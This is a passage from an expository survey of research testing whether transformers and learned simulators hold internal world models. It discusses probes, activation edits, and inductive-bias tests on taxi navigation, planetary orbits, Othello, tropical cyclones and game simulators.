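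### The map inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations when a taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. For 99.6% of intersections, the resulting vectors identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time.

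The network also uses these vectors. Beckmann and colleagues chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required a different move to reach it. They subtracted the vector for the taxi's actual intersection and added the vector for the other. The network then output the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used vectors for random intersections.

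A structural theory also needs evidence about the relations between intersections, in this case the streets that connect them. Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's vector, gave the network a legal move and checked which intersection's vector grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the vector for the intersection at the other end. A linear function of the vectors also predicts latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, but the researchers have not shown that the network uses those coordinates. The network chooses among legal moves using a separate circular representation of the direction to the destination. Removing this "compass" leaves the moves legal but makes distant destinations much harder to reach.

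They trace the bad routes to errors about the taxi's position. The network packs vectors for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of activation space, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the vector for a wrong one can become stronger and make an illegal move more likely. This happens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the map-drawing test. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors.

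A low compression score can also mean that the network lost track of its position after the routes ended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended in the same state. The network had the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed but moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

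If weak position signals cause the failures, strengthening them should help. Adding the correct intersection's vector after every move raised the share of fully legal routes from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on routes with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed, so either the edit did not fully repair the signal or the failures have another cause as well.

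In the networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, the vectors reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and the researchers could recover few of the streets. Yet both networks had a working compass. They had learned part of what navigation requires, enough for ordinary trips but not for detours. Vafa and colleagues' probes had found the current intersection in more than 90% of examples from these networks, but that result came from a different method, and an average over examples can hide poor results at rarely visited intersections.

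Random walks take a taxi down streets that no sensible route would use, which may be why networks learn the map better from them. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games kept making legal moves after other moves were forced on it, and one trained on championship games did not. Architecture matters too, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from using more layers. Its test trips require planning no further ahead than the training routes did, so a planning failure is less likely to be mistaken for a faulty map.

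### Planetary orbits and the inductive-bias probe

Every one of these tests keeps the network's weights fixed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead asked what a network learns from a small amount of new data. A network with few examples has to extrapolate, and its inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. If it has learned the state of a system, they argue, it should extrapolate according to that state. Despite its name, their inductive-bias probe is not a small model trained on activations. It works as follows:

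1. Choose the states that the network should have learned. In one of their examples, a token moves left or right along a line of five positions, and the state is its current position.
2. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state, for instance by labelling each position 0 or 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune the network on a few examples of the task, then record its answers for other sequences.
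4. Repeat with many invented tasks, starting from the original network each time, and compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

Sequences that lead to the same position should always get the same answer, and sequences that lead to different positions should often get different ones. The researchers score these two properties separately. Without the second score, a network could get a perfect score by giving every sequence the same answer. For quantities that vary continuously, they compare the network with an "oracle", a model that receives the true state as its input.

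Their main example was a transformer trained on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it on 100 invented tasks based on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

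F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. One of the formulas was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

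The five formulas don't show that the fine-tuned network contains five different laws of force, because when predictions are poor, a formula search will return whatever happens to fit the sample. The results do show that the network follows no simple law of force.

### What the fine-tuned network had to work with

Fine-tuning a network to test what it represents may damage the representation. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report that linear probes on unchanged networks recovered inverse-square scaling with a correlation above 0.90, even under conditions unlike those in training. Evaluations that adapted the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. The information can therefore be present even when fine-tuning fails to bring it out. This doesn't show that the network used the information, and Vafa and colleagues had already objected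 that a probe can read many descriptions of the state from the same activations.

The orbit network may also have lacked an accurate map of space. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, whose vectors started out random, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the trained network's token vectors in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) and found that the best linear direction recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network can't compute a force that depends on distance if it can't measure distance accurately.

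They then trained transformers on a simpler set of orbits, giving the coordinates as plain numbers and adding some noise to the inputs. What these networks encoded depended on how many past positions they were given.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Given a long history of a planet's positions, a network can fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as Kepler might have done. This gave better long-range predictions than computing forces. A network without Newton's law can therefore still mirror something real about orbits. But if something struck the planet, the old ellipse would no longer apply, while the law of gravity would. Liu and colleagues expect, speculatively, that the Newtonian network would predict better after such changes.

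Their evidence comes from probes, without edits, and the result for force has a simpler possible explanation. Over a short time step Δt, the force divided by the planet's mass is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

A network that is given two positions receives the last two terms as input and must output the first. A linear probe could combine all three terms to recover an approximate force that the network never computed.

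Another problem for the original study is that some of the failure may reflect what the training data left out. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without encoding the mass. But the force on the planet is proportional to its mass, which the oracle received and the orbit network did not. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the general point that a state can contain everything needed for prediction and still lack distinctions that matter for another purpose.

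Othello offers a clearer case of a structure that a network doesn't use on a new task. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on the game scored no higher than an untrained network on either measure. It scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, and the untrained network scored 0.71. For telling boards apart, the scores were 0.62 and 0.84. Yet edits to Othello-GPT show that a similar network uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

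The test's design can explain part of this. The invented tasks labeled each board at random, so two boards that differed by one disc could have opposite labels. A network that represents each square separately will extrapolate from one board to a nearly identical one, and so score badly. Its activations may also record the order of the moves, so fine-tuning could use differences between two games that reached the same board.

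Vafa and colleagues suggest instead that the networks group boards by their legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, the incorrect boards it produced often had exactly the right legal moves. Every network they tested also gave more similar answers to pairs of boards with the same legal moves than to other pairs. This grouping doesn't rule out a more detailed structure, since the random-walk taxi network groups its intersections in the same way and still has an accurate map.

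### Storms that look alike

Even a sound structure may cover only part of its domain. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, tested this with tropical cyclones, using a strict definition of structural isomorphism. Let y be the physical state of a system and z the network's activations. The two are structurally isomorphic if

z = Ay + ε,

where A is a linear map that never sends two different states to the same point, and the error ε stays within fixed limits. The same map has to work under all conditions. If it does, a single linear function can recover the physical state from the activations, and that function should also track changes in the state and respect known physical laws.

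Yao and colleagues' benchmark, TC-Bench, combines infrared satellite images of 3,928 storms from 1980 to 2024 with records of each storm's wind speed and central pressure. Lower pressure means a more intense storm. They trained linear probes on general-purpose image networks such as DINOv3 and CLIP, leaving the networks unchanged.

The probes worked fairly well for moderate storms. Below 980 hectopascals, errors rose sharply for both pressure and its change over three hours. The probes also began to violate a known relation between pressure and wind: at the same central pressure, storms near the equator should have stronger winds than storms farther away. The probes' estimate of this difference was off by about 20% for moderate storms and 55% for intense ones.

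The cause seems to lie in the activations. Storms at 905 and 915 hPa can look almost identical from above, and DINOv3 gives intense storms very similar vectors. The effective number of dimensions in which the vectors vary falls by about 60%. More flexible probes had the same problem. A network trained from scratch to predict pressure did better on intense storms, so the images contain some of the missing information, but general image training does little to make a network keep it.

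A more familiar test would have missed the problem because it does not single out intense storms. In that test, Yao and colleagues trained on data from all but one weather agency and tested on the remaining one. The predictions were still good, even though the agencies cover different storms.

Yao and colleagues say that passing their probes is necessary but not sufficient for what they call scientific alignment. A linear probe can show that a network encodes pressure, but not that the network uses it. They also prove that if the errors in the state and its changes stay small, the decoded path of a storm will stay close to the true one after an intervention. But the theorem assumes that the network keeps receiving images of the altered storm. A network predicting the path without new images would need its own internal states to change in the right way.

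### Editing a learned simulator once

Some networks, such as learned simulators of games or physical scenes, can run on their own by predicting the next frame and then using that prediction as input for the one after. Researchers call these networks world models, whether or not their internal structure mirrors what they simulate. A demanding test of that structure is to edit the internal state only once and check whether the later predictions follow from the change.

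Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, did this with three simulators, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, each on three tasks. They compared edited and unedited runs with the same actions and the same random noise. If q(h) measures the accuracy of the prediction h steps after the edit, the immediate gain is the difference in q(0), and the sustained gain is

(1/8) Σ [q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h)], summed over h = 1 to 8.

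As a reference, they patched in the activation the simulator would have had if given the real frame. In one case from the platform game CoinRun, this raised STORM's accuracy about the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit. The sustained gain was positive in all nine combinations of simulator and task, averaging from 0.9 to 10.8 percentage points. In five of the nine, it shrank as the run went on.

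So the simulators can carry a corrected state forward, at least for a while. But the patch replaces a whole activation, so it doesn't show which relations inside it matter. Ten methods that had to work out an edit without the real frame did much worse, and most of their gains were small. Three beat the patch on sustained gain, but only with DreamerV3 on the pole-balancing task Cartpole. Training an edit on its effects over the next four steps helped in some cases.

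In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) made a more specific edit. Their simulator has a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide in a box. They compared its hidden states on pairs of runs that were the same until one disc's velocity changed, and found four directions that captured enough of the difference. A linear formula then gave the edit for any requested change in velocity within a limited range.

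After one such edit, the simulator ran for 12 steps without new observations and produced a path close enough to the intended alternative to meet criteria Liu and Chen had set in advance. The method also met their requirement that it work on at least two of three newly trained networks. It worked when they changed both components of a disc's velocity at once, although they had fitted the formula only to changes in one component. As in the common-cause networks, one edit had several correct consequences, in this case over many later steps.

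The task was not entirely new, because the simulator's training data included sudden changes of velocity. Edits to position failed the tests of whether they changed only what they should. The effect of a velocity edit also spreads quickly through the rest of the hidden state. Liu and Chen do not claim that the four directions are a complete model of the discs.

Editing a simulator's internals doesn't show whether it responds correctly when something changes in the world. In 2026, Vakalis introduced a test for this called the Intervention Gap. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the test applies the same intervention in the real environment and in the simulator's imagined one. It revealed differences between the two effects. Suppose a real pole leans 3 degrees when left alone and 8 degrees when pushed, while the simulator predicts 4 and 6. The simulator is off by only 1 degree for the untouched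 pole, but it predicts that the push adds 2 degrees when it actually adds 5.

These invented figures could come from a simulator with the wrong causal structure or from one that starts with a wrong internal state. To tell which, a researcher could patch in the activation from the real frame just after the push. If the later predictions become accurate, the simulator can predict the consequences once it has the right state. If they are still wrong, either its rules for updating its state are faulty or the patch left out information the predictions depend on.
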